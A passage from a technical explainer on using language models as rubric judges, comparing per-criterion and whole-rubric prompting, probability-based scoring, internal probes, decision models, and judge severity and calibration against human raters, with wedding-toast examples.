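instead of $n(S+c)$. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the developer pays in full for the 1,200 shared tokens once per toast and a tenth for the other 19 calls. Separate calls then cost about 1.3 times as much as whole-rubric judging. If all the toasts answer the same request, whole-rubric calls can cache the instructions and the rubric as well, and the ratio rises to about 1.7.

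The saving depends on prompt order because the shared text has to come first. In Farzi's prompt, the criterion comes before the query and the passage, so the cached part would end before the passage begins. Putting the criterion last would keep the query and the passage in the cached part.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many calls as judging them together, but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, depending on the judge. With separate calls, a garbled answer also loses only one verdict instead of 20.

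### Agreement with people in PRIMEAPE

If separate calls reduce halo, their judgments might also agree better with people's. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRIMEAPE* on 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better response or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice.

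Twelve judge models then made the same choices under four conditions. They judged all five criteria in one call or each in a separate call, and either gave only verdicts or first wrote a one- or two-sentence reason for each criterion. The measure was macro-F1 over the three possible answers (A, B and tie), on a scale from 0 to 100. An unreadable verdict counted as an error.

| Change | Effect on average macro-F1 |
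|---|---|
| Separate calls instead of one, without reasons | −0.2 |
| Separate calls instead of one, with reasons | −3.0 |
| Adding reasons to the single call | +1.4 |
| Adding reasons to separate calls | −1.5 |

Without written reasons, then, separate calls made almost no difference on average. With reasons, they lowered macro-F1 for every one of the twelve judges.

Part of the 3-point gap comes from weak judges that struggled with the answer format. In single calls, the three judges with the most unreadable verdicts gained 7 points from writing reasons, and far more of their verdicts became readable, while six of the other nine judges got worse when they wrote reasons. But when Mikhailov and colleagues looked only at the seven judges that gave readable verdicts at least 90% of the time in every condition, separate calls with reasons still scored 2.3 points lower.

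The loss from adding reasons to separate calls was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points, and close to zero for naturalness and overall quality. People had called 72% of the pairs a tie on truthfulness, and the judges chose ties much less often. Having to write only about truthfulness may lead a judge to report differences that people would ignore. The reasons in separate calls were longer, averaging 65 tokens instead of 33, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

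The reasons were not a reliable check on the verdicts either, because they usually supported the verdict even when it was wrong. When a judge disagreed with the human choice, people who read only its reason identified the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the human choice in just 2%.

The 3-point result warrants caution. Mikhailov and colleagues chose each language's prompt wording by how well it worked in single calls, using the same data, which probably gave single calls a small advantage. They also collected only one answer per judge in each condition. Only one person labelled each pair, though someone else reviewed the work, so it's unknown how often two annotators would have agreed.

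The effect is also small compared with other problems. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of only 49.4 in single calls without reasons. Swapping the order of the two responses changed about 35% of verdicts on average. Across three wordings of the prompt, the top-ranked judge stayed the same in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

The other judges were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-mini. Newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the Qwen models as their developers' top models, and the Llama models and GPT-4o-mini are older still.

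### Conflicting criteria in Multi-Crit

Halo does the most damage when one response is better on one criterion and worse on another, as with a funny toast that ignores the guests. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around such cases. It has 425 prompts that combine an image with a question, each with two responses, and 1,425 human judgments, each on a single criterion. On 315 of the prompts, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another.

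The prompts cover open-ended tasks, such as describing a picture, and reasoning tasks with a checkable answer. The criteria for open-ended tasks are completeness, visual grounding, factuality, creativity and clarity. The criteria for reasoning tasks include logic, efficiency and willingness to explore alternatives.

Xiong and colleagues compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging all the criteria in one call. They tested four judges, which always wrote a justification before each verdict. The joint prompt told the judge to analyse every criterion independently. One of the measures, trade-off sensitivity, is how often the judge chooses different responses on at least one pair of conflicting criteria, among prompts where people's preferences also conflict. The table gives percentages, with accuracy averaged over the criteria.

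| Judge and task | Sensitivity, separate | Sensitivity, joint | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 66.0 | 38.8 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5, open-ended | 62.6 | 60.7 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| o4-mini, open-ended | 64.6 | 58.7 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, open-ended | 66.5 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 84.4 | 58.7 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 78.9 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
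| o4-mini, reasoning | 83.5 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 75.9 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 71.0 |

Joint judging reduced trade-off sensitivity in seven of the eight cases. The drop was very large for GPT-4o on both kinds of task and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on reasoning. GPT-5 barely changed, with a fall on open-ended tasks and a rise on reasoning tasks that each amounted to four prompts. Newer models have since replaced all four judges.

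One example shows how the loss happens. A user asked for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket, with a description of his hair. The first response gave one bracket, the 30s, but mentioned "period attire" that the picture didn't support. The second gave "late 30s to early 40s" and invented nothing. People preferred the first response for completeness and the second for factuality, and o4-mini agreed when it judged each criterion in a separate call. When it judged the criteria together, it preferred the first response on both. Under factuality, it again penalised the second response for its age range and overlooked the invented clothing. It let a fault on one criterion affect its judgement of another, much as humour affected the judgement of cultural awareness in Toast C.

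Lower trade-off sensitivity does not necessarily mean worse judging, though, because the measure counts differing verdicts across criteria whether or not they are correct. A judge that tossed a coin for each criterion would score at least 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on open-ended tasks, joint judging lowered sensitivity by 4 points but raised accuracy by 3. The GPT-4o results are more convincing evidence that joint judging does harm, because both measures fell.

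### Why the results differ

The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. PRIMEAPE measures agreement with people, while trade-off sensitivity measures whether a judge's verdicts can differ from one another. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were tested on both benchmarks, agreed with people more often in joint calls in PRIMEAPE when they wrote reasons, and they also did so on Multi-Crit's open-ended tasks.

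Results for single scores, rather than pairs, follow the same pattern. In the essay audit, separate calls roughly halved halo. But when Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with human labels, they found the two procedures about equally accurate in most cases with newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Separate calls therefore seem fairly good at making scores more independent, but that doesn't reliably bring them closer to human scores.

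The human scores may contain halo too, which could explain how a judge can become more independent without becoming more accurate. PRIMEAPE's annotators judged all five criteria for a pair on one form, so an overall preference could easily have influenced several of their answers. A judge with a similar tendency would then get credit for matching them. Multi-Crit's annotators considered one criterion at a time, which should have made their verdicts more independent.

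The benchmarks also differ in how often the criteria conflict. In PRIMEAPE, people preferred different responses on different specific criteria in only 10% of pairs, compared with 74% of prompts in Multi-Crit, which selected for conflict. When the same response is better on nearly everything, a judge that relies on its general impression will usually be right. On a criterion it can't judge well, it may even do better by relying on that impression than by judging the criterion itself.

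The scoring format probably matters less, but it can hide halo. Suppose Toast C deserves a 3 for cultural awareness but gets a 4. The error shows up when the toast is scored on its own, but not when it is compared with a toast that deserves a 1, because Toast C wins either way. If the two toasts are close, however, even a slight general preference can decide the comparison, so pairwise judging doesn't always make halo look smaller.

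Joint calls hurt GPT-4o much more than GPT-5 when the models act as judges, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for its successor. The developer can test this by running both procedures on a sample in which the criteria conflict and comparing the results with human verdicts collected one criterion at a time. For the toast rubric, I expect separate calls to be most useful for humour, warmth and cultural awareness, while simple checks such as the couple's names could share a call.

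### The order of the criteria

Another weakness of whole-rubric judging is that a criterion's score can depend on its position in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with stories scored on six criteria and news summaries scored on four. They rotated the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position, and kept the responses and the 1-to-5 scale the same.

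The six judges were GPT-OSS (20B and 120B), Qwen3.5 (9B and 27B) and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Across the ten criteria and six judges, position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 levels, depending on the judge and the data set. The largest gap was 0.80 levels, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. A shift that large could easily move a toast's humour score above or below a pass mark of 4.

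These judges had only a short description of each criterion, with no description of the levels, and were told not to explain their scores. A fuller rubric might make the scores steadier. Xu and colleagues also didn't test the latest closed models, which may behave differently.

Averaging scores over several orders significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of the 12 combinations of judge and data set, compared with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on stories, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Some of the gain may come simply from averaging answers to different prompts, because the judges ran at temperature zero, where repeating an identical prompt gives nearly the same answer each time.

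Using the same order of criteria for every toast takes fewer calls than using several orders and makes comparisons between toasts fairer, but the order still shifts the scores. Judging each of the 1,000 toasts with three random orders of the criteria would take 3,000 calls, still far fewer than the 20,000 needed to judge each criterion separately. Order can't affect the scores in per-criterion judging because the judge sees only one criterion at a time.

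## How a level is read from a judge model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When a judge model is about to write its score for a toast's humour, these probabilities show how likely it was to give each level. Developers can take the number the judge writes, average the numbers from several runs, or use the probabilities directly.

### Three ways to get a level

Using the number the judge writes works with any model. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, so the written number is the level with the highest probability.

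To average several runs, the developer raises the temperature so that the judge picks levels at random in proportion to their probabilities. The judge then scores the same toast repeatedly.

The third method computes the expected level from the probabilities:

$$E = \sum_k k \, p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability of level $k$. One call gives the value that the average of many runs would approach, but not every provider supplies the probabilities.

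Suppose a judge gives these probabilities for the humour of two more invented toasts.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.35 |
| Toast E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.65 |

The most likely level is 3 for both toasts, so the written numbers would tie, but Toast D's expected level is clearly higher. Averaging over enough runs would show the same difference. With five runs per toast, though, Toast D would fail to come out ahead about 18% of the time. With 20 runs, that falls to about 2%.

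An expected level can mislead when the probabilities have two peaks. On the earlier scale for cultural awareness, level 1 is for toasts that insult or stereotype the guests, and level 5 is for toasts built around well-chosen details. If a joke could be read as either affectionate or insulting, a judge model might give each of these levels a probability of one half. The expected level is then 3, which is for toasts that would suit a wedding in any country, even though neither reading of the joke fits that description. The formula also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced.

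### G-Eval and the problem of ties

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *G-Eval*. They noticed that judges often gave most responses the same number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many responses tied. GPT-4 didn't supply probabilities at the time, so they estimated them from 20 runs at temperature 1. The expected level for GPT-4 was therefore the average score from those runs.

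On the SummEval news summaries, using probabilities raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, using probabilities lowered GPT-4's result from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues argue that the many ties in the whole-number scores inflated the 0.446 figure.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a larger test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Four judges compared responses on RewardBench and MT-Bench, where people had marked the better response in each pair. The expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and data.

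Most of the accuracy gained by using the expected score instead of the most likely one seems to come from breaking ties. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each RewardBench response separately from 1 to 9, without an explanation, its accuracy was 72.2% with the most likely score and 79.3% with the expected score. The most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and each tie counted as half right. On those pairs, the expected score favoured the better response 69% of the time, which accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. Even with scores from 1 to 99, Llama's most likely scores tied on 24% of pairs, and GPT-4o's tied on 20%.

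Expected levels are therefore most useful for ranking similar responses. They help much less if the developer rounds them to whole levels, because 3.35 and 2.65 both round to 3.

### Explanations narrow the probabilities

Wang and colleagues also had the judge write a brief explanation before its score. On a scale from 0 to 1, this reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a RewardBench response from 0.103 to 0.039, probably because the explanation ties the score to one line of argument. Once the judge has written that the closing joke is unoriginal, a 5 for humour becomes very unlikely, even if it was plausible before. The expected level then adds little to the written score.

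With expected scores, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. But explanations helped small judges a lot when they chose the better of two responses without scoring either. On MT-Bench, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without explanations. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models that reason at length may behave differently.

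### LLM-Rubric: predicting each person's score

A judge's probabilities may also differ systematically from human ratings, and people differ from one another. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Rubric*, trained a small network to correct for both. The method has four steps:

1. The judge, GPT-3.5, answers nine questions about a conversation in separate calls. Eight cover specific qualities, such as naturalness and conciseness, and the ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4.
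2. The program records the probability of every possible answer to every question, rather than just the likeliest answers.
3. A small neural network takes all these probabilities and predicts how a particular human rater would answer. Some of its weights are the same for everyone, while others are specific to that rater.
4. The final score is the expected value of the predicted answers.

The network first learns to predict all nine answers and then trains further on overall satisfaction alone. The training data were 741 ratings that a pool of 24 raters gave to 250 artificial conversations about Microsoft's cloud services. Hashemi and colleagues then tested the network on 223 conversations between real people and an AI assistant. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, in levels.

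| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's likeliest answer | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Judge's expected answer | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Always guessing the average rating from the training data gave an error of 0.82, which was lower than the error of the judge's own answers. Removing the rater-specific weights reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.20.

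The low errors are hard to reconcile with the modest correlations. On the artificial conversations, the full method had an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40, while guessing the average gave an error of 0.82. If a prediction has correlation $r$ with the ratings, its error can't be below $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the ratings' standard deviation, or about 0.75 here. Perhaps Hashemi and colleagues calculated the correlation differently, for example within each rater's scores. Both measures improved, but it's unclear how much the method really reduced the error.

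GPT-3.5 is now very old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Later work still combines whole distributions. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) combine the distributions of several judges, using weights that vary by example. Across 16 test settings, the method's average rank correlation was 0.039 higher than that of the best single judge run locally, and the method did better in 12 of them. They also found that no score range, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, was reliably best across judges and data sets.

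### Signals inside the judge

Even a judge's output probabilities may leave out information that the model has computed. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in two open judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The judges scored the SummEval summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, using five described levels. Each reported score was the expected level, rounded.

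The researchers recorded the judge's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes at each layer, just before it gave its score. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert these into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries that experts had rated highly, or on summaries that experts had rated poorly. This left between 42 and 87 features per criterion. When they shuffled the expert ratings among the summaries, only about 2 to 6 features passed the same test.

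Finally, Haldar and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the median expert rating from the selected features. They trained it on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320. Training on expert ratings gave the probe an advantage over the reported score, so for a fairer comparison they also trained the same kind of model on the judge's five output probabilities. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

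| Judge and criterion | Reported score | Model using output probabilities | Probe using internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, coherence | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, consistency | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, fluency | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
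| Qwen, relevance | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The probe beat the reported score in seven of eight cases, although the two gains on relevance were small enough that they could be due to chance. In all eight cases, it also beat the model that used output probabilities.

The fluency result is less dramatic than it looks, because the experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while both judges usually gave lower scores. Before rounding, the judges' scores had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings, so the judges were mostly too harsh rather than wrong about which summaries were better. The rubric may have contributed to this harshness, because it penalised formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. Learning from the output probabilities alone closed most of the gap. The gains on coherence are better evidence that the activations contain information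 missing from the scores.

The study covers only two judges of similar size, one layer of each, and older systems' summaries of English news articles. Summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and test data. The results don't show that the judges use these features when scoring, or what the features represent. Automatically written descriptions of Gemma's features mostly concern numbers, code and other unrelated topics. Haldar and colleagues suggest using probes to diagnose a judge rather than to replace its scores. Diagnosing a judge of humour this way would require an open model and probably hundreds of toasts that people had rated.

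### Small models as judges in training

Reinforcement learning needs very many verdicts, so a judge that takes little compute is especially useful. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to get a yes/no verdict from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The model can write its verdict, a program can compare the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", or a probe can predict the verdict from the model's activations.

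On science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.44 against GPT-4o's verdicts. Comparing probabilities gave 0.45 and the probe reached 0.84, but only the probe had been trained on GPT-4o's labels. Fine-tuning the model on such labels raised the macro-F1 of its written verdicts to 0.71, and on a second, more uniform benchmark, the fine-tuned model's verdicts scored higher than the probe.

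Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. Its rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as judge, and to 0.594 with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. The larger judge took 10.7 times as long to judge answers, but the whole training run took only 1.26 times as long. An 8-billion-parameter probe was more accurate on fixed answers but raised the trained model's score only to 0.506, possibly because it gave many answers nearly identical extreme rewards, which left little difference to learn from.

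GPT-4o supplied the labels for the probe and also graded the final answers. Training against a probe that imitates GPT-4o would naturally raise GPT-4o's scores. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases, so the improvement was at least partly real. They didn't compare the probe-trained model with the model trained by the larger judge.

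### Decision models

Some newer models, called decision models, read a response and a set of questions with fixed answers, then give a probability for each answer without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open model built on Qwen3.8-27B. One request can cover a toast and its whole rubric.

Both models offer three types of question. Noul returns the probability of "yes", and Rao and Callison-Burch counted anything above 0.5 as a yes. Choice returns a probability for each option, and they took the most likely one. Score returns the expected level on an ordered scale, which they rounded to the nearest level. All of these rules for graded criteria would give Toasts D and E a 3 for humour, but a developer could keep Score's unrounded values of 3.35 and 2.65.

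Even after rounding, the two ways of reading a level can give different results. Across seven data sets with graded criteria, Jev was significantly more accurate with Score questions than with Choice questions on four, and significantly less accurate on none. The Decider was more accurate with Score questions on two and less accurate on two. The comparison is imperfect because the Choice questions also let the model answer "cannot assess".

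Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. In the earlier example of 1,000 toasts and 20 criteria, whole-rubric judging uses 3.2 million input tokens, so it would cost about 13 cents. Decision models are often about as accurate as small language-model judges, though they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Matching responses to level descriptions

*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) describes a judge built for rubrics. An encoder based on Qwen3-8B turns the response and its criterion into one vector and each level description into another. The program measures the cosine similarity between the first vector and each level's vector, multiplies it by 100 and converts the results into probabilities. If the similarity is 0.61 for level 4 and 0.60 for level 3, level 4 is about 2.7 times as likely, because $e^{100 \times 0.01} = e \approx 2.7$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide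 to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that such models decide by measuring distances in a space learned during training, so they don't need to generate text.

RubriX was trained on 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria. Part of its training penalised larger errors more heavily, so predicting level 1 for a toast that deserved a 5 was penalised more than predicting level 4.

RubriX's makers report that, on rubrics held out from training, it chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Jev and 49.8% for an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge. Those rubrics came from the same sources as the training data, which favours RubriX. Jev was the most accurate judge on six of eight sets of human ratings. It beat RubriX by 11.6 percentage points on SummEval and by 14.1 on yes/no checks of legal answers. RubriX is therefore a better choice for a developer who can train it on similar rubrics than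 for one with an unfamiliar task.

RubriX's clearest advantage is speed. It can store and reuse the vectors for the level descriptions, so each verdict takes about 28 milliseconds regardless of the rubric's length. Jev takes about 211 milliseconds with five levels of 3,000 tokens each. But RubriX never processes the response together with a level description, and Paramasivam and Rajkumar acknowledge that this limits verdicts that depend on a specific fact. A single vector might capture that a toast is playful but not whether it gives the right meaning for Esi's name.

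### What is lost without a written reason

A probability without an explanation is less useful to a developer. Toast A's 4 for humour came with an explanation that its closing joke was stock, which shows what to rewrite. A decision model would return only the 4. Narrower criteria can recover some of this detail. For example, a separate criterion could test whether the closing joke is particular to Kwame and Esi.

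Explanations can also reveal misunderstandings. If a judge gave a low score because it mistook an office joke for an insult to Kwame's family, a sentence of explanation might show this, while a probability of 0.8 for level 2 would not. Some verdicts also need intermediate steps. To check that a toast states nothing false about Ghanaian customs, a judge has to find each claim and compare it with its own knowledge, which may be easier if it can write the claims down.

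Still, a fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict look sound, as the PRIMEAPE results showed. One compromise is to score every toast from the probabilities and then ask a language model to explain only the low or uncertain scores. This keeps most of the savings. A person should still check the explanations against the toast.

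## Judge severity, shared errors and comparison with human raters

Severity is a judge's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than a reference, usually human ratings. A judge model with this tendency can put toasts in nearly the right order and still give most of them the wrong level. As with the generous judge in the earlier example, severity matters for enforcing a pass mark but not for choosing the best toast.

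### Right order, wrong levels

Suppose people give three toasts 1, 3 and 5 for humour, and a judge gives them 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but the judge is one level too low on average and uses only half of the human range. The mean squared error separates these faults:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (J_i-H_i)^2 = (\bar J-\bar H)^2 + (s_J-s_H)^2 + 2\,s_J s_H(1-r)$$

Here $J_i$ and $H_i$ are the judge's and people's scores for toast $i$, $\bar J$ and $\bar H$ are their averages, $s_J$ and $s_H$ are their standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The first term measures severity and is 1 in the example. The second measures the difference in spread and is 0.67. The third, the only term that depends on the correlation, is zero. Adding one level to every judge score would remove the severity, but the judge would then overrate the worst toast and underrate the best.

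Real judges behave like this too. Rao and Callison-Burch compared decision models with language-model judges, and had the decision model Jev score 258 essays by English learners on six graded criteria. Jev's rank correlation with the average of two trained raters was 0.48, the same as the correlation between the two raters. Yet Jev matched the human level only 13% of the time, while the raters matched each other 51% of the time. The human raters put 36% of the scores at levels 4 and 5, while Jev and the three language models in the comparison put at most 4% there.

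When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every verdict, accuracy rose to between 47% and 60%, depending on the judge. They chose that correction using the same essays, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. Rounding human averages such as 2.5 upwards made the judges look harsher, but most judges still scored about one level below the unrounded averages.

Severity doesn't explain every disagreement between judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, compared three judge models on 200 samples for each of its measures. It found that the judges disagreed about the order of responses, which adjusting for severity can't fix, nearly as much as about the scores themselves.

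### An audit of twelve essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters*, from August 2026, treats judge models as an exam board would treat human markers. Its author fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The study uses 2,377 essays, of which 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 are English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay. Twelve judge models from four providers each scored the Portuguese essays three times, and eleven of them did the same for the English essays.

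ENEM essays get up to 200 points on each of five skills, for a maximum of 1,000. The table shows six of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

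The most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart. By comparison, a difference of one 40-point step on each of the five skills would total 200 points. All twelve correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56, and the judge with the highest correlation, Opus 4.6, was one of the harshest.

The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so we can be less certain that the judges were too harsh than that they differed from one another. The English essays provide a better human comparison because they had two trained raters. Those raters differed by about 1% of the score range on average, whereas the gap between the most lenient and the harshest judge was 15% to 33%. The extremes of eleven judges will naturally be further apart than two people, so the audit also compared standard deviations and found that severity still varied 8 to 15 times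 as much among the judges as between the raters.

Severity may also depend on how good an essay is. On the Portuguese essays, the judges gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Chance accounts for some of this, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a rater happened to underrate. To remove that effect, the audit sorted the English essays by the first rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. On two of the four sets of essays, the judges still scored weak essays higher and strong essays lower than the second rater did. The pattern disappeared on another set and reversed on the fourth.

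Some of the planned tests showed no effect. In one, removing each judge's severity changed the ranking of judges by agreement with people no more than chance would. The test could have missed small changes, but it gives no reason to think that severity misleads people about which judge ranks essays best.

Running a judge repeatedly doesn't make it less severe either. Nine judges gave sufficiently stable scores with one run and the other three needed two, but a stable score can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same problem when judges compare two responses. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with reliability above 0.95. Each response appeared in both positions, so an unbiased judge would have split its verdicts evenly between them, but the share for the first position was 19 percentage points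 away from an even split for Qwen and 13 for Gemini.

### New versions have new severities

The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

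A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its average score fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. Knowing the provider isn't enough to predict whether an update will make the judge harsher or more lenient, since one Sonnet update made it more lenient and the next made it much harsher.

In four of the five cases, agreement with human raters changed along with severity, although the audit's author had expected only severity to shift. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so the platform's software could account for part of the shifts. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so that judge has no English scores. Anthropic has since released newer Claude models, and their severity would have to be measured separately.

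### Do judges show more halo than people?

As planned, the audit also compared the judges' halo with that of human raters. It measured halo as the correlation among errors on different criteria, after allowing for each essay's quality and each rater's severity. The judges averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, while human raters averaged 0.15 on two sets of the English essays. The difference was just above the preset threshold of 0.10.

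But the languages, essays and criteria all differed in that comparison. In a later check, the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and this time the human raters showed more halo than most of the judges. On one set of essays, the median judge's halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

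The audit leaves the comparison open until someone repeats it with a plan fixed in advance. The estimates for the same human raters rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 only because the second analysis included the judges in its statistical model. The author also ran the check after seeing the first result, and might not have run it if that result had gone the other way.

### Correcting a judge with human-scored examples

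Calibration adjusts a judge's scores to match human ratings. In its simplest form, people score a few essays, and the developer works out how much the judge's scores differ from theirs on average and subtracts that difference from every later score. The audit tested this on Portuguese essays that were not used to calculate the correction. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, averaged over the judges.

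| Correction | Human-scored essays | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Subtracting a constant gave most of its possible benefit with only ten essays, and going from 30 essays to 100 gained only 2 points. Fitting a straight line can also correct for a judge that uses too narrow a range of scores, but its advantage here was too small to distinguish from chance. The last method, which converts a judge's score at each percentile into the human score at the same percentile, did worse, probably because 100 essays are too few to estimate the conversion well.

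The remaining error of 154 points is still large, and most of it is disagreement about which essays are better, which a simple correction can't remove. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. The audit concludes that none of its judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

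A correction for a judge's severity may not carry over to another rubric. When judges were asked for one overall score instead of five skill scores, their severity shifted by anywhere from 0.79 human standard deviations harsher to 0.41 more lenient. Rewording the English rubric also changed which judges were harshest. A developer who calibrates a judge on the humour of office toasts would therefore need new human scores to calibrate it on cultural awareness, and probably for humour too after rewriting the level descriptions.

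### Judges that make the same mistakes

If judges erred independently, one could catch another's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in a comparison first posted in September 2026, using 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion. The pairs form nine data sets, drawn from seven public benchmarks with human labels. Two data sets have only yes/no criteria, and the other seven have mostly graded ones. The judges were two decision models, Jev and the Decider, and three low-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

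On all seven graded data sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. The table gives average quadratic-weighted kappas for Jev and the three language models.

| Data set | Between judges | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| English learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 |
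| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Replies in PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 |

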